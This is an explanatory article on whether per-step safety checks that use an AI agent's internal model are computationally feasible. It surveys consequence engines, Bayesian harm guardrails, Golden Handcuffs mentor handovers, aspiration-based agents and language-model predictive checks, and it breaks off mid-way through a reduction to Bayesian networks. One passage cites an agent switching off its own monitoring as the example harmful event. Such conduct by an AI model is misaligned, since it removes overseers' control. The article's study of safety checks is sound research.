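# The NP-hardness objection to safety checks that run on an AI agent's internal model

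## What a check on an internal model is, and what makes a calculation hard

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions one after another, such as running a command or moving a robot arm. Several proposals for making agents safe use the agent's internal model, which is its representation of the world. Before each action, a safety calculation uses this model to estimate what would follow from the candidate actions, which are the actions the agent is considering. If the estimate for an action is bad enough, the agent does something else. This kind of calculation is a per-step check.

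The NP-hardness objection to these checks comes from computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. Informally, the objection is that in any model rich enough to be useful, no fast general method exists for calculating exactly whether an action will lead to harm, so an agent that must finish this calculation before every action will never act, and the design is unworkable.

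Stenseke (2023) made a related philosophical argument in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, which examined the problems a machine would have to solve under the main moral theories, found most of them intractable, and concluded that "perfect moral machines are impossible". An agent could fall well short of perfect and still be safe enough to use, and much of the dispute over per-step checks is about the gap between the two.

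### The agent's loop and the generic check

For example, an agent might run a small water plant with 15 valves, each either open or shut. The agent observes the plant, lists its 30 candidate actions (open valve 1, shut valve 1 and so on), uses its internal model to predict what each would lead to, and chooses one. Then it acts, observes the result and repeats the cycle. The check happens after the agent predicts and before it chooses.

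Write $h$ for the history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, and $a$ for a candidate action. The generic check computes the probability of harm given both, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$ that the designers have set in advance, say one in a million:

$$\text{reject } a \text{ if } P(\text{harm} \mid a, h) > \tau$$

This is close to the rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), where the system declines any action too likely to violate a safety specification, and "harm" means such a violation. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead withholds an output if it would raise the odds of harm, compared with saying nothing, by at least the threshold amount. *DreamGuard* (2026) adds a "hold" verdict between "pass" and "block", for cases where the evidence is weak or where risk has built up over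 several steps.

Some checks make no forecast. The one in *OSGuard* (2026), for agents that operate a computer, bases its verdict only on the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action. These checks take little compute, and the hardness objection barely applies to them. But they can miss an action that looks harmless now and causes trouble ten steps later. *SafePred* (2026) reports that predictive checks recognise long-term risks better than reactive ones, which is the reason to use prediction.

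A check also needs a rule for what happens after it rejects an action. In *OSGuard* the agent receives a short explanation and may propose again from the same state, up to three proposals in total, after which the run ends as a failure. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for an agent that fills in web forms, but a poor one for the water plant, where a tank may overflow while the agent does nothing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore calls for a conservative default action in settings like this.

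Where does the expense come from? The probability in the rule is a sum over possible futures:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, h) = \sum_{f} P(f \mid a, h) \cdot \text{harm}(f)$$

Here $f$ runs over every possible future after the action, and $\text{harm}(f)$ is 1 if harm occurs in that future and 0 if it doesn't. Each term may be easy to compute, but there can be an enormous number of them. Each future also depends on what the agent does next, so the designers must either fix the agent's later actions in advance or have the check search through possible plans.

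*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested forecasts that reached only three actions ahead on one benchmark and six on another, counting the candidate action. Constraining the agent by these forecasts still made it substantially more expensive to run, and giving them more influence did not steadily improve safety. This is an ordinary engineering expense, but the NP-hardness objection makes a much stronger claim.

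### Why a large count proves nothing alone

With 30 possible actions at each step, the water-plant agent has $30^{10}$ ten-step plans, or about $5.9 \times 10^{14}$. A computer that examines a billion plans a second needs about 7 days for all of them, and about 450,000 years for all the fifteen-step plans. Faster hardware hardly helps, since every extra step multiplies the work by 30.

Numbers like these do little to establish the objection, even though they make it feel obvious. In a city whose streets form a square grid, 50 blocks on a side, a driver going from one corner to the opposite one without ever turning back has about $10^{29}$ possible routes. Trying them all at a billion routes a second would take about 3 trillion years, but a phone finds the shortest route almost instantly.

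The phone can do this because routes share parts. If the shortest way from A to C passes through B, its first stretch must be a shortest way from A to B. An algorithm can therefore store only the shortest distance found so far to each street corner and discard the longer routes. For a map with $n$ points, Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives an estimate of about $n^3$ steps to find the shortest distance between every pair of points. The grid has 2,601 corners, so finding the shortest distance for every trip in the city takes roughly 18 billion steps, or 18 seconds at a billion steps a second.

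So a count of plans shows only that one method, trying every plan, is slow. Calling the problem itself hard is a claim about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### Classes of problems, and reductions between them

Complexity theory deals mostly with decision problems, which are questions with a yes-or-no answer for each input, such as "Is the probability of harm from this action above one in a million?" The size of an input, $n$, is the number of symbols needed to write it down. For a road map, this is the number of symbols needed to list the junctions, roads and lengths. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed number $c$, it takes at most about $n^c$ steps on any input of size $n$, even in the worst case (the input on which it takes longest).

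The point of the definition is how differently the two kinds of growth behave. At a billion steps a second, a method that takes $n^3$ steps deals with $n = 60$ in about a fifth of a millisecond. A method that takes $2^n$ steps needs 13 days for $n = 50$ and about 37 years for $n = 60$. (A method that takes $n^{100}$ steps is also polynomial and also useless, so "polynomial" is only a rough stand-in for "practical".)

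| Term | Which decision problems it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Some algorithm answers in polynomial time | Does this map contain a route from A to B shorter than 100 km? |
| NP | Every yes-answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time | Do 300 users of this social network all know each other? The list of 300 names is the proof. |
| coNP | Every no-answer has such a proof | Does the basement stay dry under every setting of the valves? One setting that floods it proves the no. |
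| PSPACE | Some algorithm answers with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can any series of moves free the marked block in this sliding-block puzzle? |
| Undecidable | No algorithm answers correctly on all inputs, however much time it has | Will this program ever stop? Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell. |

NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP and coNP, and every problem in either of those is in PSPACE. The probability question from the generic check fits awkwardly into this scheme. One bad future is a short proof that harm is possible, but not that it is likely, because the likelihood depends on the sum over all possible futures.

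Reductions connect these problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that rewrites any input of A as an input of B with the same answer. Anyone with a fast method for B can therefore solve A quickly too, by rewriting the input and then running the method.

A classic reduction goes from a problem called 3-SAT to Clique, the social-network question from the table. The input to 3-SAT is a logical formula made of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls 3-SAT the prototypical problem of its kind in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He says in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that nobody knows a method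 for Clique significantly faster than trying all the groups.

A 3-SAT formula with 300 clauses can be turned into a network of 900 users, one for each alternative in each clause. Two users are friends if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, so a user standing for "$x$" is never friends with one standing for "not $x$". If 300 users are all friends with each other, the group has exactly one user from each clause, and making all their alternatives true satisfies the formula. Conversely, any choice that satisfies the formula gives such a group. A fast method for Clique would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT.

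A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. If it also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete, as 3-SAT and Clique are. Turing's halting problem is NP-hard but not NP-complete, because no algorithm solves it. The terms coNP-complete and PSPACE-complete are defined the same way as NP-complete, for the classes coNP and PSPACE. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability. Because reductions chain together, a single reduction from 3-SAT is enough to prove a new problem NP-hard. Reductions now link tens of thousands of problems, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others.

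The direction of a reduction is easy to get backwards. To prove that a safety check is hard, one must convert an arbitrary formula into an internal model, a candidate action and a threshold, so that the check's verdict shows whether the formula has a solution. Researchers have done this for several of the quantities a check might need. Going in the other direction, from the safety question to a formula, shows only that the check is no harder than satisfiability. Engineers do this so that they can give the formula to a program that is good at solving formulas.

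### Listed models and compact models

The water plant can be treated the same way as the road map. Its 15 valves give it only $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ settings, so an engineer could write out its entire model as a listed model, in a table with one row for each setting and one column for each action, where each entry gives the resulting setting.

Suppose the harm is a flooded basement, and flooding depends only on which valves are open. The check first marks every setting that floods the basement. It then marks every setting from which a single action can lead to a marked one, and repeats this step. After ten rounds, the marked settings are exactly those from which some plan of ten steps or fewer causes a flood. Each round reads the table of about 980,000 entries once, so ten rounds take under 10 million lookups, or about a hundredth of a second. Checking the same ten-step plans one at a time took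 7 days. For fifteen steps, marking takes about 15 million lookups, while checking the plans one at a time would take 450,000 years. If the actions have uncertain results, the same method works with probabilities in place of marks. This takes more computation, but the amount is still polynomial.

A larger plant with 100 valves has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible settings, too many to store in a table. An engineer would instead write rules, such as "if valve 12 is open and valve 40 is shut, tank C fills." A few pages of such rules describe the plant completely. This is a compact model, which is described by variables and rules and whose number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the description. A neural network that has learned to predict the plant's behaviour is compact in much the same sense, because a fixed set of numbers covers far more situations than anyone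 could list.

"Input size" also means something different in each format. It is the size of the table for the listed model and the length of the rules, perhaps a few pages, for the compact one. The same sweep therefore takes polynomial time in the input size for the listed model but exponential time for the compact model. The same question about the same plant can thus be easy in one format and NP-hard or worse in the other. The results that matter for the objection are mostly about compact models. That seems a fair way to judge the designs, since an agent that works in an open environment could hardly have any other kind of model.

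A compact model can still be easy to check. If the 100 valves fall into ten groups of ten that don't affect one another, and each group can flood only its own room, the engineer can check every setting of each group separately, for a total of only 10,240 settings. The hardness theorems rule out a fast method that works for every possible set of rules, but they don't show that any particular plant is hard to check.

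### What "hard" rests on

Even that statement is conditional, because nobody has proved that P and NP are different. If they were equal, every NP-complete problem would have a polynomial-time method. The question was still open in late November 2026, while AI systems were settling famous problems at a remarkable rate. On December 3, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that he believed P ≠ NP and did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a human or a machine. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He had just raised it by one percentage point, after Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had long treated as a preliminary step.

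NP-hard and coNP-complete problems are hard unless P equals NP. The case for the hardness of PSPACE-complete problems is somewhat stronger, because they might be hard even if P equals NP. Proofs that a problem is undecidable don't depend on any such unproven assumption.

Calling a problem NP-hard also implies less about its running time than people tend to assume. Until October 2026 many researchers worked from the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that every method for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. OpenAI disproved it that month, and so, independently, did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows slightly more slowly than $n$, roughly as $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$. Both algorithms also count the solutions of a formula, which is closer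 to what a check must compute, because a probability of harm is a weighted count of bad futures. It is therefore wrong to claim, as versions of the objection might, that NP-hard problems are known to take exponential time.

OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing yet for anyone building an agent. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version with the best bound is plain exhaustive search until the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far beyond the memory of any computer. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for other well-known NP-complete problems such as the travelling salesman, where the best methods still take roughly $2^n$ steps.

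Fortnow also points out that the answer to P versus NP may not match what can be solved in practice. Even if P equals NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use, and if P differs from NP, existing solvers could still work well on the problems people care about. A proof that P ≠ NP would make the hardness theorems unconditional, but it would not show whether the calculations a working agent faces are among the hard ones.

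## Designs that calculate before every action

Agent designs differ in what they require the agent to calculate. Some use a quick simulation that can make errors, while at least one requires a comparison that no algorithm can make in every case. So far, the designs that have run on actual tasks use either estimates or a model small enough to search completely.

### A simulator inside a robot

The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues built one of the simplest per-step checks, which they call a consequence engine. Its internal model is an off-the-shelf robot simulator. The engine simulates each candidate action from the current positions of the robot and everything moving near it, and flags the actions that end badly. Winfield calls it a governor in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), because it blocks bad actions and lets the robot's ordinary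 controller choose among the rest.

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, calculated how much simulation fits into each step. The engine runs every half second. On a laptop, the simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so each step has room for 300 simulated seconds. The robot, a small wheeled model called an e-puck, moves at up to 0.1 metres a second and needs about ten seconds' notice to get out of another robot's way. The engine can therefore test 30 candidate actions per step, simulating each one ten seconds ahead. At top speed the robot travels a metre in that time, although Winfield (2015), in *From robot swarms to ethical robots*, gave the distance as 0.7 metres.

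Each candidate action is a point on a grid for the robot to drive towards. In ten seconds the robot has 20 chances to pick a new point, so a full search through its plans would cover $30^{20}$ of them, or about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$. The engine avoids this exponential search by treating the robot as if it will keep heading for the same point for the whole ten seconds, which leaves at most 30 plans to simulate. This assumption is often false, since the robot may pick a different point half a second later.

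An action counts as dangerous if another robot comes within 0.22 metres at any moment of the simulation. Each action has a score for how well it serves the robot's goal, and the engine subtracts a penalty (typically 100 times the highest score) from the scores of dangerous actions. The robot then takes the action with the highest final score, so it chooses a dangerous action only if all of them are dangerous.

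In the corridor experiment, the robot had to cross a 2.2-metre arena from end to end while five other robots wandered about in it. The comparison robot drove straight ahead and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. Each version made 54 runs with real robots and 88 in simulation. According to Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018), the share of time that another robot spent inside the safety radius fell from about 20% to a mean of zero. But Blum and colleagues call the robot "almost perfectly safe" only in the simulated runs, where the engine's simulator matched the world exactly, and describe the improvement with real robots as large. The robot with the engine took about 50% longer to cross than the comparison robot and travelled about 30% further.

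It also needed 8 to 10 simulations per step on average, well under the budget of 30, because the engine ignores robots and destinations outside a small area around the robot.

Simulating further ahead would not necessarily have made the robot safer. Prediction errors grow with time, and a long enough simulation nearly always contains a near-collision, so every action would look dangerous and the robot would be paralysed. The team kept the forecasts between 7.5 and 15 seconds, shortening them for actions that looked dangerous and lengthening them for those that looked safe. The design does not require exact calculation, and every half second the engine discards its forecasts and starts again from the robots' real positions, which keeps errors from building up.

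The experiment's conditions were favourable, though, because a motion-capture system supplied every robot's position and the engine had a copy of the program that controlled the other robots. Adding more robots of the same simple kind takes little extra computation, but Blum and colleagues say that their shortcut will not scale well to robots with more complex behaviour, and that they have not solved the problem of the exploding search tree.

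#### Rescuing a proxy human

In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used the same engine to protect someone other than the robot. In Winfield's worked example, a robot and a human both approach a hole, and the engine scores each outcome from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous). If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0, but the human falls in and scores 10. If it drives straight ahead, both fall in. If it turns right, it bumps into the human, which scores 4 for each of them but keeps the human out of the hole.

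Under this rule, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does. Otherwise it takes the action with the least bad outcome for the human, which here means the collision. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that when the team tested this with a second robot in the human's role, the first robot diverted it from the hole in every run.

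Then they added a second proxy human, also heading for danger. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, even though it had time to save one. The videos showed that it failed because it would start towards one, switch to the other, and arrive too late for either. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports the same switching in three of five trials with humanoid robots. Winfield attributes it partly to the engine's constant re-evaluation, which made the robot "pathologically indecisive".

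The engine scored actions afresh at every step and gave no credit for finishing a rescue the robot had already begun, so a faster computer running the same calculation would have made the same mistake. Per-step checks can evidently fail for reasons unrelated to computational hardness.

### The most cautious plausible theory

The consequence engine relies on one simulator. An agent in a less familiar setting may have several candidate models and no certainty about which is right, and this is the problem that *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* takes up. What goes in is a set of theories of the world, each with a prior probability, and the data $D$ observed so far. Bayes' rule then gives each theory $\tau$ a posterior probability, which is its plausibility in the light of the data:

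$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau) \prod_{z \in D} P_\tau(z)$$

Here $P_\tau(z)$ is the probability that theory $\tau$ gave to observation $z$, so theories that predicted the data well gain ground.

Suppose the water-plant agent is considering opening valve 12, and its designers will accept at most a 10% chance of a flood.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a flood if the agent opens valve 12 |
|---|---|---|
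| The valve is sound | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| The valve is worn but holds | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| The seal has cracked | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| The pipe behind it has burst | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The obvious method is to average the last column, weighted by the posteriors. This gives 9.3%, so the check allows the action. But if the seal really has cracked, the agent has accepted a 90% chance of a flood. The paper compares averaging to a vote in a committee where one unknown member is right, which gives no protection if that member is in the minority. Using the most alarming theory would be safe, but with enough theories, some far-fetched one nearly always predicts disaster, and the agent could then do nothing.

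The guardrail looks for a theory that is both cautious and plausible. In its first version, this is the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm:

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau \; P(\tau \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau, D)$$

The check rejects action $a$ if $\tilde\tau$ gives a probability of harm above the threshold. In the example, the cracked seal has the highest product (0.072), so the estimated probability of harm is 90% and the agent leaves the valve alone.

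With enough data, this estimate is an upper bound on the true risk. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory. By the definition of $\tilde\tau$, the product for $\tau^*$ is no larger than the product for $\tilde\tau$. With enough data, $\tau^*$ also has the highest posterior, so its predicted harm must be no larger than that of $\tilde\tau$. The true probability of harm is therefore at most the estimate.

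This argument assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An acting agent breaks that assumption, because its own behaviour changes what it sees. The second version of the guardrail does not need the assumption. It ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps a theory only if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Then it takes the highest probability of harm among the theories it has kept. In the valve example, $\alpha = 0.05$ keeps the first three theories, and the estimate is again 90%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cracked seal is also excluded, and the estimate falls to 0.2%.

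If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, this version's estimate never falls below the true risk. The data come from the true theory, so they are unlikely to lower its posterior probability much. The chance that the posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times the prior is at most $\delta$. As long as that doesn't happen, the true theory stays above the cut-off, and the maximum includes its prediction.

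#### What the toy experiment found

The paper tests both versions on an "exploding bandit", a game with ten actions that lasts up to 25 steps. Each action has a list of ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten bits marks which features are valuable, and an action's average reward is the number of valuable features it has. The agent tries to earn high rewards, but any reward above a set limit blows up the machine and ends the game. The agent has one theory for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden lists and initially assigns them equal probability.

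In 10,000 games for each setting, the second version rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was near 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent died often when $\alpha$ was near 1, because few actions were rejected. At values in between, the second version did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes slightly better or worse. The first version was about as cautious as the second with a low $\alpha$. Even with a guardrail that used the true hidden list, the agent died in many games when the threshold was 10%, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of dying.

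These results give little reason to use the theorem in practice. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and the agent can hardly act when $\alpha$ is that small. When $\alpha$ was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of actions whose true risk was 50%.

The computation itself was no obstacle here. With 1,024 theories and ten actions, a step involves 10,240 harm probabilities, which a computer can work through exactly. For a realistic agent, the paper lists several things that are missing:

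- an efficient way to estimate the posteriors
- an efficient search for the cautious theory, which has to happen at run time
- a way to work with partial theories, since a full theory of the agent's data would generally be too large
- a correction for the errors of the neural networks that would make these estimates

For the first two, the paper suggests amortised inference, which means training a neural network to produce the estimates so that most of the computation is done before the agent acts. The paper also says that finding the set of theories above the cut-off is much harder than estimating the posterior alone.

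The guardrail doesn't need the exact maximum, because any number certain to be higher would also be safe. But if an incomplete search misses the most alarming plausible theory, the estimate will be too low and the check may pass a harmful action.

### Golden Handcuffs

The Bayesian guardrail needs a set of theories that includes the true one. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) broaden this set to include every environment that a computer program could simulate. Their agent is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent. AIXI gives each program a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture of programs.

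The safety mechanism depends on the reward scale. True rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. At each step it computes the value of its situation, a weighted average of the future rewards it expects if it acts as well as it can:

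$$V^*(h) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{s=0}^{\infty} \gamma^s\, r_{t+s} \;\middle|\; h\right]$$

In this formula $h$ is the history, $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), $r_{t+s}$ is the reward $s$ steps from now, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $V^*$ is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action instead. The mentor may be a human operator or an AI policy that the designers trust. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn strategies it would not have tried. These random takeovers become less frequent over time.

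A small chance of very low reward is enough to trigger the handover. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to its reward being $-L$ forever, $V^*$ is at most $1 - (L+1)p$. With $L = 1{,}999$, a probability of one in a thousand lowers that bound to −1.

#### The safety theorem

The theorem covers any event $E$ that a program can recognise from the history, for example "the agent has just switched off its own monitoring". Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program. There is a fixed constant $C$ such that if

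$$L \geq 2^{K(E) + C},$$

the agent never brings about $E$ through its own policy until a mentor has done so.

The proof relies on the breadth of the mixture. For every program that fits the history so far, the mixture also contains a modified copy that behaves identically until $E$ first happens and then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. The copy is only about $K(E) + C$ bits longer, so it has about $2^{-(K(E)+C)}$ of the original's weight. No observation made before $E$ can reduce this share, because the two programs make the same predictions until then. An action that causes $E$ for the first time therefore has at least that chance of leading to $-L$ forever, and $L$ is large enough to lower the action's value to −1. The agent's own policy acts only when its best action has a value above −1, so it will not take this one.

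An advantage of this result is that nobody has to tell the agent which events are harmful. However, it also restricts beneficial new events. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent can't achieve a good outcome if doing so requires abilities beyond those of the mentors. The guarantee also depends on the mentors never causing the harmful event themselves.

The handovers could be very frequent as well. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the safety trigger fires is at most

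$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma} \ln \frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. This limit doesn't grow with time, so in the very long run the agent almost always acts alone. But it is proportional to $L$, and $L$ doubles with every extra bit in the description of the event. Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and a true environment that needs 100 bits to describe. To guard against events with $K(E) + C = 50$, the agent needs an $L$ of about $10^{15}$, and the limit comes to roughly $8 \times 10^{18}$ steps. The true number may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't promise that.

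#### A trigger that no algorithm can evaluate

Ebtekar and Cohen remark that the trigger is undecidable. The check only requires determining whether $V^*$ has fallen to −1, but no algorithm can always do this, even if P equals NP.

They say that the agent is not computable, and they don't propose building it as it stands. They also say that an earlier variant, which guards only against events that a program can recognise quickly, is still very slow. They hope that neural networks already approximate this kind of reasoning, so that engineers could adapt existing training methods, and they call for experiments.

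It is unclear how much of the theorem would still hold under such an approximation. The guarantee comes from multiplying a tiny probability, such as $2^{-50}$, by an enormous loss. An approximate method is likely to drop probabilities that small, which would remove the protection.

### Goals that leave room for safety criteria

A maximising agent gives its designers little choice of plan, because usually only one plan, or very few, achieves the maximum. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) instead give the agent a target range, which they call an aspiration. One example is to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. Many plans will do this, so the agent can choose among them by how safe they look in its internal model.

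The agent first works backwards from the end of the task to compute which expected totals it can achieve from each state and after each action. During the task, it picks a few candidate actions and chooses among them at random, with probabilities that keep the expected total within the aspiration. Suppose the water-plant agent should leave an average of 500 litres in a tank, but the action it prefers on safety grounds allows at most 450. It can still take that action half the time if it takes one aimed at 550 the other half. The algorithm makes the probability of the preferred action as high as the aspiration allows.

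Dima and colleagues suggest several safety criteria. The most interesting is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried to, or if it broke down. The agent computes it backwards, from the end of the task:

$$H(s) = \log \sum_a e^{H(s,a)}, \qquad H(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[-\log P(s' \mid s,a) + H(s')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $H$ is 0 once the task is over. If each action has only one possible result, $H(s)$ is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still open to the agent. With ten steps left and 30 actions available at each, $H(s)$ is $\log 30^{10} \approx 34$. With only two actions available at each, it is about 7. An action that leads to the state with the lower $H$ counts as safer. The agent can compute $H(s)$ without listing the sequences, just as one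 can find the shortest route through a city without listing every route.

Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar work. Designers can also write a limit on harm into the aspiration by requiring that the probability of some bad event stay below a threshold. This resembles the rule in the generic check but applies to the whole task.

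The agent chooses among actions at random, favoring those with better safety scores. It doesn't always take the best-scoring action because the safety criteria may be flawed, like any other objective. A small error in a score changes the odds only slightly, so these criteria don't need an exact calculation. However, the agent may still choose a dangerous action, which a check with a threshold would rule out. The guarantee about the aspiration is stricter and does depend on correct values.

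Dima and colleagues describe the method as having linear complexity, but it is linear in the size of a model that lists every state explicitly. The preparation takes time proportional to the number of combinations of a state, an action and a possible next state. After that, the time needed for each step grows in proportion to the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of states. The preparation is easy for the 15-valve plant, but for the plant with 100 valves and 200 actions it would cover more than $10^{32}$ combinations for every step of the task.

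For larger problems, Dima and colleagues propose learning the necessary values by trial and error instead of computing them. They report promising preliminary results for tasks with a single measure of success. They also mention dividing a complex task into subtasks, each with its own aspiration.

### Language models that predict outcomes

Most language-model agents have neither a simulator nor a table of states, but they can ask a language model what an action would lead to. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), the agent proposes several actions for the current web page, a world model predicts the result of each, and a judge model gives each result a confidence score with a reason. If every score is low, the agent receives the reasons and proposes new actions. Earlier agents of this type had to take one of their proposed actions even when all were bad.

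The delay and expense of each action depend on how many predictions the agent makes first. The agent in *R-WoM* (2025) simulates $k$ steps ahead for each of $m$ candidate actions, which takes $m \times k$ predictions if the model predicts one step at a time. With five candidates and three steps, the agent makes 15 predictions before acting, plus five judgements if a judge then scores each outcome. At two seconds a call, these 20 calls would take 40 seconds in sequence, or about 8 seconds if the agent handled the five candidates in parallel, though the number of calls would be the same. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) names this growth in delay and expense as a limitation of its method.

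The number of predictions stays small because the model follows one line of events per candidate action, much as the consequence engine does. If it considered five actions at each of the three steps, it would need 155 predictions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes the same trade-off between shallow lookahead, which takes little computation but misses later consequences, and deep tree search, which takes far more computation.

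The check in this design uses one model's description of what will probably happen and another model's assessment of that description. Neither model tries to add up all possible futures, so exactness hardly applies. The practical concern is whether the predictions are accurate. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* warns that wrong predictions could lead to unsafe actions and says that real deployments would need human oversight.

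*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a planner that uses a learned model to simulate each candidate action, discards those whose predicted path breaks a safety rule, and defers the decision if none are left. An earlier version of the work reported 36 times fewer safety violations than with a Transformer, the standard neural network behind language models, but the new paper explains why that result was misleading. The earlier model was supposed to learn which variables affect which others, but it learned no such links in any run. The test only checked whether a model could predict that setting a variable to a value gives it that value, and the Transformer failed because the unsafe values lay outside the range of its training data. The result is therefore no evidence that the planner could predict indirect consequences, which is the purpose of a predictive check.

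The five designs ask for very different degrees of precision:

| Design | Quantity | Does it need the exact value? | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence engine | Whether another robot comes within 0.22 m in about ten simulated seconds | No; it replaces its estimates every half second | 8 to 10 simulations on average, within half a second on a laptop |
| Bayesian guardrail | Highest probability of harm among the plausible theories | The proof assumes exact posteriors, but an overestimate is also safe | 10,240 harm probabilities in the toy game; no efficient method yet for realistic theories |
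| Golden Handcuffs | Whether expected future reward is −1 or lower | It needs a correct yes or no | No algorithm can always give the answer |
| Aspiration-based agent | Achievable totals, and safety scores such as disordering potential | Yes for the promise about the goal, no for the safety scores | Proportional to the number of actions, after a preparation proportional to the size of the listed model |
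| Language-model agent | Predicted outcome of each candidate action, and usually a judge's score | No | $m \times k$ predictions for $m$ candidates and $k$ steps, plus any judgements |

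## Predicting the consequences of an action

The central hardness result for checks that do need exact values comes from Cooper (1990), who proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. Bayesian networks are among the simplest compact probabilistic models, and the result also applies to any richer kind of model that can express them, such as a simulator with random events.

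### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a list of variables, with arrows that show which variables directly influence which. The arrows never form a loop. The variables with arrows pointing to a given variable are its parents. Each variable has a table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. To find the probability of a complete outcome, in which every variable has a definite value, one multiplies the matching entries from all the tables:

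$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Suppose heavy rain (probability 0.2) and a jammed valve (probability 0.1) can each flood the basement of the water plant. The table for the flood gives a probability of 0.9 if both happen, 0.1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The probability of rain, a jam and a flood together is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018. Adding the corresponding probabilities for all four combinations of rain and jam gives an overall flood probability of 0.044.

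A Bayesian network with 100 yes-or-no variables, each with at most three parents, needs at most 800 table rows, yet it gives a probability to each of $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ complete outcomes. The check represents a candidate action by setting a variable directly, such as "valve 12 is open", and then computes the probability of another variable, harm. Simple addition takes one term for every combination of the remaining variables. Proving that the problem is NP-hard requires a reduction from a known NP-hard problem, because the length of this sum doesn't rule out a faster method.

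### Turning a formula into a network

The reduction starts from any 3-SAT formula and builds a network whose probability of harm reveals whether the formula has a solution. The network has three kinds of node:

- For each variable of the formula, a coin: a node with no parents that is true with probability 1/2.
- For each clause, a node whose parents are the coins it mentions. It is true exactly when at least one of the clause's alternatives holds.
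- A harm node, which is true exactly when every clause node is true.

Only the coins are random, and they settle everything else. With $n$ coins there are $2^n$ equally likely outcomes, and harm occurs in those that satisfy the formula. So

$$P(\text{harm}) = \frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^n}.$$

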